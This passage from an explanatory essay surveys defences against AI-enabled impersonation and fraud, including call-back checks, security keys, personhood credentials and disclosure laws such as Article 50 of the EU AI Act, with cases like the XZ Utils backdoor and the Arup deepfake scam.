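People had already used the same method with more success. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent about two years helping with XZ Utils, a compression program found on many Linux computers, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually added a hidden way into computers that used the program. The maintainer didn't notice, though he had corresponded with Jia Tan for much longer than the engineer who did, Andres Freund. Freund discovered it in March 2024, before most systems had installed the affected versions, because logging in took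 about half a second longer than it should.

### Calling back

Some defences work even if nobody notices a mistake. In a *call-back check*, a person who gets an important request ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender through a number or address they already had. This works however good the imitation is, and it works against human impostors too.

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call where deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to confirm the transaction. He transferred about $25 million, and discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office. Contacting head office before the transfer would have saved the money, however convincing the deepfakes were.

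An executive at Ferrari did better that July. A caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked him for help with a confidential deal. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and took it as a reason to check rather than as proof. He asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The best measurements of such checks concern stolen passwords. Google reported in 2019 that sending a code to a user's phone blocked all automated attempts to take over accounts, 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. Physical security keys, small devices that users plug in, blocked every attack of all three kinds. An attacker can talk a user into reading out a code, but a key checks the website's address and won't work on a fake site, even if the user suspects nothing. These figures show that a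 well-designed check can work even when a person fails to notice the deception, though they don't measure protection against romance fraud or fake colleagues.

A call-back requires an independent way to reach someone, but Anna has only the contact details the pilot gave her. She could ask staff at the harbour where he says he worked, but they might reasonably refuse to discuss former employees with a stranger.

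### Proving that someone is a person

Anna's forum could instead require all its members to prove that they are people. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called *personhood credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and gives them one. The person can use it to join a forum without revealing their name, and cryptography prevents two forums from working out that they share a member.

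Such a credential limits how many accounts one person can have on a site. The operator who needed 950 accounts would have to get credentials from 950 people. Some people would sell or lend theirs, but probably for more than 26 cents each, and a forum could ban the credential instead of just the account.

However, a credential can't show who writes the letters. The workers in a scam compound are real people, and each could qualify for one and then paste in messages from a language model. A verified pilot might be more dangerous, because Anna would trust him more. Few sites have adopted such credentials, so nobody knows how much deception they would prevent.

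Privacy is a serious objection, especially when the issuer uses biometrics to tell people apart. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that each signs up only once. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same that May. Issuers that rely on identity papers instead would exclude many people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million have no official identification.

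Verification can also silence people with good reasons to stay anonymous. If the pilot's brother had existed and had seen the water company's test results, he might not have dared to post about them on a forum that checked its members, even if the cryptography would have protected him.

### Rules for platforms and developers

Many platforms already ban deceptive automated accounts, but enforcement is weak. In 2024 researchers at the University of Notre Dame managed to post a harmless test message from a bot on all eight social media platforms they tried, including Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and X. Meta's platforms were the hardest and suspended several of their accounts first, so enforcement can at least make deception harder. The Zurich team posted undisclosed AI comments on r/ChangeMyView even though the forum already prohibited them, and fraudsters are even less likely to obey such a rule.

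Some governments require disclosure by law. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. This law would probably not cover the pilot, who sold nothing and mentioned no election.

The European Union's rule is broader. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, sound and images, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

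These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. It gave extra months to add the machine-readable marks only to providers whose systems were already on the market. Two months is too short to tell whether the disclosure duty has reduced deception.

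Even full compliance with the disclosure duty would mainly reduce identity deception, since labels do little to make arguments less persuasive. The operators who most need to disclose are also the least likely to do it. An operator abroad with a freely available model, for example, has little to fear from a European fine. The duty should work better on companies like the owner of Ashley Madison, which had customers and a bank account and which a regulator could find.
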